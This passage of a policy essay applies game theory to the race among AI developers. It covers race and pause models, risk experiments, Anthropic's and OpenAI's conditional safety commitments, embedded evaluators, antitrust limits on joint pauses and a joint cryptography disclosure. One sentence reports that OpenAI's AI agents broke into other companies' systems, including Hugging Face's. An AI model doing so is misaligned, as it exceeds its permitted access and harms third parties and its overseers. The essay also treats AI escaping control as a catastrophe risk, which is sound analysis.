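Other critics question whether winning is worth so much. Katzke and Futerman (2024) start from two assumptions that are supposed to justify a race between states, namely that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and that states care most about survival. They argue that such a race would also risk war between great powers, so the states face a trust problem rather than a prisoner's dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, add that racing makes a country's opponents more likely to race. Grace (2026), in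 *AI as a Trojan horse race*, argues that going fast is not clearly good, even for a selfish racer. If any of these critics is right, *W* is smaller than it looks, or racing has downsides that the simple model leaves out.

### Does one developer's restraint make anyone safer?

In the LessWrong model, a second racer does not increase the danger, because whoever builds superintelligence first can stop or defeat any later one. A developer that holds back alone therefore gives up its chance of winning without reducing the danger. The result changes if the loser's system could also escape control, independently of the winner's, and cause the same catastrophe. A second developer would still gain (1 − *p*)*W* by joining the race, but it would add (1 − *p*)*pD* to its expected losses. It should join only if *W* is greater than *pD*.

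With the earlier payoffs, this means *p* must be below about 11%. The game is a prisoner's dilemma below 10% and a stag hunt only between 10% and 11%. Above 11%, each developer should hold back whatever the other does, so it needs no assurance about the other's choice. If the loser's escaped system would cause a catastrophe only half the time, the stag hunt's upper boundary rises to 22%. The post's author accepts in the comments that the boundary depends on this probability. The danger from a second system may therefore matter as much as the danger from the first.

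*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can race or pause. A state that wins by racing causes a catastrophe 15% of the time, while a state that pauses develops AI safely but is less likely to win. The outcome depends on the ratio of a catastrophe's harm to the value of a safe victory. The table applies the paper's formulas to a winner-takes-all race, first between equals and then with one state far enough ahead to have an 88% chance of winning if both race or both pause.

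| Stable outcome | States are level | One is clearly ahead |
|---|---|---|
| **Both race** | Below 1.6 | Below 1.4 |
| **Both race or both pause** | 1.6 to 8.9 | Never |
| **Leader pauses, laggard races** | Never | 1.4 to 3.6 |
| **Both pause** | Above 8.9 | Above 3.6 |

In this model the laggard is the main threat to restraint, whereas in the LessWrong model it was the leader. A leader that pauses in this model keeps most of its chance of winning, so it loses little by pausing. In the LessWrong model, a halt takes the prize away from both developers, and the leader loses more because it was more likely to win. Which developer will resist an agreement therefore depends on whether the agreement preserves the leader's advantage.

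Roussel and colleagues cite open letters, opinion polls and new government safety institutes as signs that leaders increasingly fear losing control of AI, which would make a joint pause more likely. These signs do suggest growing concern, but the outcome in their model depends on how bad the catastrophe would be relative to the value of winning, and a government that takes superintelligence more seriously may raise its estimates of both. Roussel and colleagues leave for future work the case in which the two sides have different beliefs about the danger.

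Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, treats restraint as a matter of degree. In the model, three companies each choose a fixed share of their computing power to devote to making AI more capable. Going slower gives safety research more time. But going faster improves a company's chance at the prize, and each company takes into account only a third of the danger that its own speed adds.

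Gan calculates how much safer another month of delay must make the industry to be worthwhile. If the companies choose together, the month must reduce the cumulative hazard, a running total of the risk, by 0.0025. A company choosing alone needs a reduction of about 0.083, or 33 times as much. Most of the difference comes from the contest for the prize.

| | Length of the dangerous period | Chance of catastrophe |
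|---|---|---|
| **Three companies racing** | 18 months | 75% |
| **The same, but speed doesn't affect who wins** | 55 months | 12% |
| **A common rule for all three** | 69 months | 6% |

The first row is an assumption. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and sets the strength of the contest so that the companies race at that speed. The other rows show what follows if the scenario is right.

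A voluntary promise to go at the common pace would fail in this model, because each company would gain by speeding up again. So the companies have a social contract available but not a convention, even though the risk is far higher than the 20% that produced a stag hunt in the LessWrong model. In the LessWrong model, the first developer to race creates all the danger, whereas each of Gan's companies can go slightly faster and add slightly to the danger. Gan's companies also have no chance to retaliate.

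One company's restraint also achieves much less than a common rule, because its rivals slow down only partly. Gan finds that if every company immediately published its discoveries about capabilities, they would all slow to the common pace, because none could get ahead and each would bear the full risk of its own research. In practice, publication is slower and less complete, and it would also help foreign rivals.

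If promises alone fail, punishing developers who break them might work. In 2022, The Anh Han and colleagues studied this with a model in which developers copy successful strategies. They found that punishing all risky development can suppress innovation that would have been worth the risk. Letting developers choose whether to make a safety commitment, and punishing only those who break one, avoided this problem. But somebody still has to detect violations and impose the punishment.

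### Rivals who can see each other

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any moment and respond to each other. Safety research advances at a steady speed *g*, and the firms can advance at any speed up to 1. Both are in danger whenever the more capable firm is ahead of safety research. Each firm's profits grow with its own capability at a rate α and shrink with its rival's at a lower rate β. The firms can race, or they can advance no faster than safety research, which Fudenberg and Koh call pacing.

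What happens depends on the effective hazard, a single number for the danger of racing from the point where capability and safety are level. Suppose α is 2, β is 1 and *g* is one half:

| Effective hazard | Stable patterns |
|---|---|
| **Below (1 − *g*)(α − β) = 0.5** | Racing only |
| **Between 0.5 and 1** | Racing and pacing |
| **Above (1 − *g*)α = 1** | Pacing, but not racing at all times |

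Below the lower boundary, both firms earn more when both race than when both pace, so the game is a deadlock. Between the boundaries, the game resembles a stag hunt. In one example from this range, a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing earns about 1.5% less than if it had raced from the start, and that small loss is enough to keep the race going.

When the firms can see each other's progress, they do not face a prisoner's dilemma. They can sustain pacing whenever both prefer it to a general race, because each knows that the other would respond at once if it sped up. The shared preference that makes restraint a social contract is then enough to make it a possible equilibrium as well. But the firms' preferences here depend only on their own profits, so they may still prefer a race that is terrible for everybody else.

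Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that can see a rival's new system only when it is deployed, some time after it was built. At intermediate levels of danger, pacing lasts only if this delay is short enough. With a longer delay, both firms may still prefer pacing, but each would gain by secretly building a lead. When the danger is very high, pacing can last however long the delay is.

A pause between countries can also become harder to maintain as it goes on. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), a country six months behind would need 12 months to catch up with a leader that had stopped. But if both sides keep adding computing power during the pause, a country that cheated after two years would need less than six months. The other side then has less time to respond, so deterring a secret breakout takes more monitoring. In the main example, monitoring is worth its cost for about 19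 months. If it cost half as much, the pause could last almost 32 months, and if it cost twice as much, the pause could not begin.

### What people do in experiments

In 2012, the economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg published an experiment about climate change that tested how people respond to a shared danger. Groups of ten could contribute chips to avoid a catastrophe. Each player had ten chips worth 10 cents each and ten worth €1 each, and every chip contributed paid 5 cents to everyone in the group. If the group contributed fewer than 150 chips, each player lost €15.

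When players knew the threshold, most groups reached it. If the others were about to contribute 149 chips, the last chip would save a player €15, so it was well worth the €1 it cost. Uncertainty about how much they would lose by falling short made little difference.

Cooperation collapsed when the players knew only that the threshold was somewhere between 100 and 200. This uncertainty turned their coordination problem into a prisoner's dilemma. Within that range, an extra chip reduced the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point, which was worth 15 cents to the player who contributed it. Including the 5 cents that every chip paid, a player got back 20 cents for giving up €1, although the group as a whole gained €2.

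In a 2014 experiment, Barrett and Dannenberg varied the amount of uncertainty and found that behaviour changed sharply once the range was narrow enough. With the payoffs above, an expensive chip is worth contributing only if the range is narrower than about 16 chips. This suggests that restraint among AI developers will be hard to achieve, since nobody knows how capable a system has to be before its makers are likely to lose control of it. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model, by contrast, always know exactly where the danger begins.

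Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had pairs of people compete in a simplified AI race. In each round, a player could move one step safely or one and a half steps unsafely. Unsafe moves paid more immediately but increased the player's own risk of a setback if that player won or tied. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after each further round.

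The researchers had predicted that players would be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but found no significant difference. The players' general attitudes to risk didn't predict their choices either, but their rivals' behaviour did. In the fullest analysis, which covered 338 players, the odds of an unsafe move were roughly 80% higher after the rival had made one. Players who were behind tended to take more risks than those who were ahead.

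Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns only after their original predictions had failed, so they need to be confirmed in a new experiment. Unsafe moves also endangered only the player who made them, so a reckless rival could hurt a safe player only by winning. The risk of a shared catastrophe might make people more cautious, or it might make restraint seem futile once a rival had started to race.

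## What AI developers have promised and done

In that experiment, people responded more to what their rivals did than to the size of the danger. The companies that build the most capable AI systems have put in writing how far their restraint depends on their rivals. Readers can therefore ask whether each of these real competitors would keep holding back if the others stopped, whether it would gain by stopping alone, and whether it prefers that all comply.

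### The Seoul commitments

The broadest promise is the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), which 16 companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, agreed to in May 2024. Others have joined since. According to a summary on Longterm Wiki, each signatory must define thresholds for "intolerable" risk and commit not to develop or deploy models that exceed them.

The promise makes no exception for what rivals do, so it looks like one of unconditional restraint. But each company sets its own thresholds. A company with high thresholds can keep its promise while building systems that another signatory would consider intolerable, so rivals learn little from its signature.

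The commitments are also voluntary, and companies had been slow to keep a similar earlier promise. Four developers agreed at the Bletchley summit in 2023 to let government testers examine their models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites an April 2024 Politico report that three of them had not yet done so.

### Promises, conditions and permissions

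Anthropic had made a more definite promise in 2023, in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. PC Gamer quotes the company's statement that the policy required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up. The promise applied regardless of what other developers did.

Anthropic dropped this promise in February 2026. The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to a collective action problem. The danger to society depends on what every developer does, so if a careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this situation had not yet arisen but seemed likely enough to prepare for. Semafor reports that a board member welcomed the new policy as more flexible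 than "tying [ourselves] to the mast". But Odysseus had himself tied to the mast because he expected to change his mind, and people usually make binding promises for the same reason.

Three commitments in the new policy depend on competitors. The first two concern "highly capable" models, which roughly means AI that could replace Anthropic's whole research staff or that has doubled the pace of AI progress. In a securities filing in November 2026, Anthropic said it had met this threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

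- If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay its own work as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. This lasts only as long as it believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that case, it will match or exceed their safety measures, and delay its own work until it does.
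- If a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay anything.

The first commitment applies when Anthropic has the least to lose by restraint. In the Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model, a bigger lead also allows the leader to be more careful. The second applies when Anthropic has the assurance a stag hunter needs, that others will cooperate too. Neither covers the case in which rivals are close behind and nobody knows how careful they are, which is when a race is most dangerous. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but it hasn't promised to.

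OpenAI takes a different approach in its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how it handles severe risks. In April 2025, OpenAI announced that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards "at a level more protective". Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this clause, which allows OpenAI to move towards a rival's lower standard.

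Anthropic's and OpenAI's conditions may look alike, but they differ in what happens when nobody is sure what the others are doing. Suppose two companies make the same promise to each other:

| What both promise | If both hold back | If only one races | If both race |
|---|---|---|---|
| **To hold back whatever the other does** | Both keep their word | The racer breaks its word | Both break their word |
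| **To hold back unless they know the other is racing** | Both keep their word | The racer breaks its word | Whoever raced first broke its word |
| **To hold back if they know the other is holding back** | Both keep their word | The racer breaks its word if it knew | Both keep their word |

Under the last promise, two companies can race indefinitely without breaking their word, because neither ever has evidence that the other is holding back. The promise makes restraint possible but does not start it. Anthropic's second commitment has this form. OpenAI's clause is closer to the promise in the middle row, since its safeguards stay in place until OpenAI confirms that a rival has released a dangerous system without them. In this one respect, OpenAI's clause is stronger than Anthropic's commitment, although OpenAI's is the one that drew criticism.

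OpenAI's clause is weaker in other ways. It covers safeguards on OpenAI's systems, while Anthropic's commitment also covers delaying development. OpenAI's clause also lets the company respond to a rival's lower standard but doesn't require it to match a higher one.

Allowing OpenAI to relax its safeguards when a rival does can discourage cheating, as tit-for-tat does, because a rival gains less by dropping its safeguards if it expects OpenAI to follow. But OpenAI says only that it "may" follow, after checking that doing so would not add much risk. A rival could therefore reasonably expect to keep most of its advantage.

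A unilateral promise gives rivals the most information, but they may respond by racing instead of holding back. Anthropic evidently feared something like the prisoner's dilemma. But by withdrawing its promise, it also removed a reason for restraint from any rival in a stag hunt, where each developer prefers to hold back if the others do.

It may have weakened its later promises as well. The blogger Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, treats the change as a matter of trust and asks how far the company broke its word. Anthropic issued nine versions of the policy between September 2023 and July 2026, and its board can approve another at any time. The company publishes each new version by the day it takes effect, so rivals would quickly learn that it had removed a promise, but they would be slower to learn that it had broken a promise still in the policy.

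### Would they stop if the others did?

In June 2026, Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, which discusses AI systems that could design their own successors without human help. The company would like the world to have the option of slowing or pausing development. Anthropic writes that "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" if there were a way to verify that other leading developers had stopped.

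This is a forecast rather than a promise, but it helps with the three tests. Anthropic expects to pause only if the other developers do, so it would not keep up a general pause that they abandoned. It apparently prefers a general slowdown to none, since it says an effective one would probably be good. But training an AI system is much easier to hide than a missile silo, and Anthropic thinks every developer would have an "enormous" incentive to defect quietly, since whoever continued while the others paused could take the lead.

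Anthropic's account implies that a general slowdown would currently be a social contract but not a convention, at least if its rivals share its preference. Reliable verification could make it a convention too, by removing the gain from secretly continuing development. A meaningful pause would also need agreed rules on what starts it, what ends it and who decides. Those rules would help with the problem of ambiguous precedents.

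Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since favoured slowing down over stopping. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed that companies admit outside evaluators, that companies in democracies then coordinate on standards and on limits to the rate of progress, and that governments seek agreement with authoritarian states. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) called a halt "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because, he argued, authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

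This affects the third test, though it doesn't flatly contradict the June essay, which concerned a temporary pause that developers in several countries could verify. A company can prefer a general slowdown to a general race but prefer the race to a complete stop, so the answer depends on whether compliance means slowing or stopping, and on who has to comply. If Chinese developers do not take part, American companies that pause will all face rivals that have made no commitment.

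Other leaders have been less specific. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably to Amodei's September proposal. Semafor reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators.

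Many of their employees agree. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that more than 1,200 people at leading AI companies signed a statement asking the US government to support international work on ways to control the pace of automated research, though not calling for a pause. All this suggests that a preference for general restraint is fairly common among developers, and that they increasingly know this about each other. But a vague preference is easy to express, and none of these leaders has said how much they would slow down if a rival stood to gain from it.

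Companies have also held back without waiting for anyone else. Altman said that OpenAI had to pause training after its AI agents broke into other companies' systems, including those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic delayed its latest model by six weeks to improve its protections (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Amodei said the delay could be longer if the company was not satisfied by January.

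Neither company made its pause conditional on what rivals did, so both count as unconditional restraint, but they are modest examples. OpenAI had just had an alarming accident, and Anthropic delayed a release, which does not in itself stop a company from developing its next model. A company may accept a six-week delay whatever its rivals do, but not a year-long one.

### "Not a safe AI company"

On 18 November 2026, a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first, The Next Web reported. The organisers also cited Anthropic's decision in February to drop its unilateral commitment to pause. They counted more than 1,000 signatories within a week, including the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker.

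A company can warn against a race while taking part in it without contradicting itself, since it may sincerely prefer that nobody race and still do best to race when others do. But a company that meant to race regardless would have reason to issue the same warnings, because they might persuade its rivals to slow down. Some sceptics suspect something similar, and Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* notes that such warnings can look like a business strategy.

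The critics have a stronger case about the February decision, because Anthropic gave up its promise before the situation that was supposed to justify doing so had arisen. Outsiders therefore never found out whether the company would have kept its promise under pressure, or whether its example would have influenced anyone.

Karpf accepts that competition encourages recklessness but denies that the industry should police itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei proposed a slowdown. A leader may lose little by restraint if the agreement preserves its lead, as in the model by Roussel and colleagues. Amodei says that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Companies that are behind may see a slowdown as a way of keeping them there, even if Amodei's concern is sincere.

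Amodei's November essay appeared 12 days after the statement and answers much the same charge. He argues that a careful company at the front can start a "Race to the Top", because other companies can copy its published safety methods and its good practices attract talented staff. He says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and that those companies become much more interested in the practice after a few recruits have done so. He also says Anthropic would stop if he came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

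If this works, it changes the payoffs. A practice that attracts enough staff and customers is worth adopting whatever rivals do, so a company doesn't need assurance that they will adopt it too. But, like the fine discussed earlier, the benefit has to outweigh what a company could gain by dropping the practice. A better reputation might well justify publishing a safety report, but it is much less likely to justify giving up the lead in a race that the companies expect to transform the world.

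The spread of outside evaluators is some evidence for Amodei's view. In September 2026, Anthropic committed to admitting them, and OpenAI announced a similar arrangement in November. But by then companies had also pledged to work with them in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, so Anthropic's example may not have been the main reason for the spread.

### What evaluators can tell a rival

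Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reports that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, has begun working inside the company with much the same access as an employee. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the team has six members, and Anthropic can require them to redact some sensitive findings. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These organisations work within an agreed scope and publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

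Anthropic says it cannot publish all its evidence, because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, such as information about computing power and training. A rival would need this commercially sensitive information to tell whether Anthropic had secretly sped up. Evaluators can get round this problem by examining the figures and publishing only their conclusions.

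How much this reassures a rival depends on how likely the evaluators are to expose a breach. Suppose a rival starts with confidence *p* that a company is holding back. If the company is not holding back, the evaluators discover and report this with probability *c*. They never raise a false alarm. After a clean report, the rival's confidence should rise to:

*p* / [*p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*)]

In the competitive stag hunt, a firm needs to be more than two-thirds confident before it holds back. The less it trusted its rival to begin with, the more reliable the evaluators have to be:

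| Confidence before a clean report | Share of breaches that evaluators must expose |
|---|---|
| 50% | More than 50% |
| 40% | More than 67% |
| 30% | More than 79% |
| 20% | More than 88% |

Redactions can make a clean report much weaker evidence of compliance. If evaluators discover 80% of breaches, a clean report raises a rival's confidence that the company is complying from 40% to 77%. If the company can keep a quarter of those discoveries out of the public report, outsiders learn of only 60% of breaches, and a clean report raises the rival's confidence to 63%, which is no longer enough.

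Evaluators who report that a company has kept all its commitments may also tell rivals little about how fast the company is developing AI. Since February 2026, Anthropic has been able to race without breaking its policy as long as neither of the policy's two main conditions is met. To assure rivals of restraint, evaluators would have to report on the pace of development itself, and someone would have to define an acceptable pace. Anthropic plans to publish a policy framework on the pace of development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

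Assurance also has to be mutual. METR's work at Anthropic can reassure OpenAI about Anthropic, but Anthropic learns nothing from it about OpenAI. METR now works with both companies, which helps, but if a third developer close to the frontier admits no outside evaluators, the other two still have reason to worry.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic, which can revoke its authority at any time. The lack of authority would be a serious weakness if METR were a regulator, but it matters less if METR's role is to assure rivals. METR does not need the power to stop Anthropic if its reports let rivals respond in time, and rivals would probably notice if Anthropic removed it. The lack of independence is a bigger problem, because a rival that suspects the evaluators of leniency will give little weight to their favorable reports.

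In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic announces that it and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in embedded evaluation over five years. Anthropic also acknowledges that nobody has yet set standards for what evaluators may see or how they should report it, or settled how to fund them.

### Why the companies cannot simply agree

The obvious next step would be a written agreement, with evaluators to check that everyone keeps it, but this might be illegal in the United States. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) explains that the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh the benefits of an agreement between competitors against its harms, but they automatically condemn a few kinds, such as agreements to limit output. A joint pause is, on its face, an agreement among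 competitors to stop developing and releasing products.

Even a court that weighed benefits and harms might refuse to consider safety. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this as "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". The law is based on the assumption that competition leads to better results, so a defence that competition is too dangerous is unlikely to succeed. Felstead thinks AI companies might have a better chance, because the risks are catastrophic and fall mostly on people outside the market, but a company's lawyers would probably not want to rely on that argument.

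The legal risk depends on the design of the pause. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed a scheme in which a developer stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities. Other developers are then told and stop work on similar models until someone has found a way to make them safe. Felstead compares several versions of it:

| Version | What a company can count on | Antitrust risk |
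|---|---|---|
| **Each company decides for itself** | Public pressure on its rivals | Low |
| **Each has a contract with the same auditor** | Its rivals' obligations to the auditor | Easier to defend, but still uncertain |
| **The companies agree with each other** | Its rivals' obligations to it | High |

Felstead observes that the features that would make a pause work, such as firm commitments, notification, verification and penalties for defection, would also prove an illegal agreement. Companies therefore face more legal risk as they gain more assurance of each other's restraint. Lewis's oligopolists avoided this problem by relying on a tacit understanding. AI companies could try the same, but if they can't discuss the understanding, they can't specify which capabilities should trigger a pause or arrange to inspect a rival's computers. The joint commitments that Gilbert describes, in which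 each party owes its restraint to the others, are even closer to what the law forbids.

The uncertainty can discourage cooperation that would turn out to be legal. A company that loses an antitrust case may have to pay three times the damage it caused, and state attorneys general can sue even if federal agencies decide not to. Amodei concedes that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support.

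Federal agencies could help by issuing guidance, and they opened a joint inquiry into collaboration between competitors in February 2026. The Mercatus Center, a research centre that favours free markets, responded that collaboration in AI can increase competition, but it too listed output restriction among the harms that regulators should look for. Felstead's cleanest solution, which resembles Hobbes's answer, is a law that requires developers to stop at specified thresholds, since obeying a law is not a conspiracy. Amodei also calls for legislation in his November essay, including speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development.

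Legal suspicion of safety agreements is justified because the leading companies could use them to protect their profits or keep newcomers out. Felstead does not want to give these companies a general exemption.

### The cryptography statement

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI issued a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) saying that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government, consulted it about what to disclose and when, and restricted access to the findings. They are not publishing their methods or the exact dates of their discoveries.

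Each company would probably keep its methods secret even if the other published. Both are still moving their systems to newer standards without these weaknesses, and they expect to finish in the first half of 2027. Until then, a company that published a working attack might help criminals attack its own systems and those of its customers. If both had found the same weakness and one revealed it, the other would gain little from either keeping it secret or publishing it.

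For the same reasons, neither company seems likely to gain by publishing alone, and each surely prefers that both stay silent. Their secrecy therefore fits the definition of a social contract, with general publication as the state of nature. But it is better described as unconditional restraint, because this shared preference isn't needed to explain it.

Anthropic's earlier conduct supports this. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, July 2026) describes attacks on HAWK, a new digital signature scheme, and on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use, and Anthropic published both. Two cases prove little, but the obvious difference between this case and the later one is the danger to the public, not anything OpenAI did.

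The companies also withheld only their results and did not slow the research behind them. In the statement, they cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. People give much the same reason for continuing the race as a whole. The case is therefore weak evidence that the companies could agree to slow down.

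Other parts of the arrangement may depend more on what the other company does. Each would presumably like the credit for being first, so if one published its dates, the other would have less reason to withhold its own. Both are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. These safeguards could make a model less useful to honest security researchers, and a company that added them alone might lose those customers to the other. Each therefore has some reason to want assurance that the other will keep its safeguards, but the statement describes no way to check.
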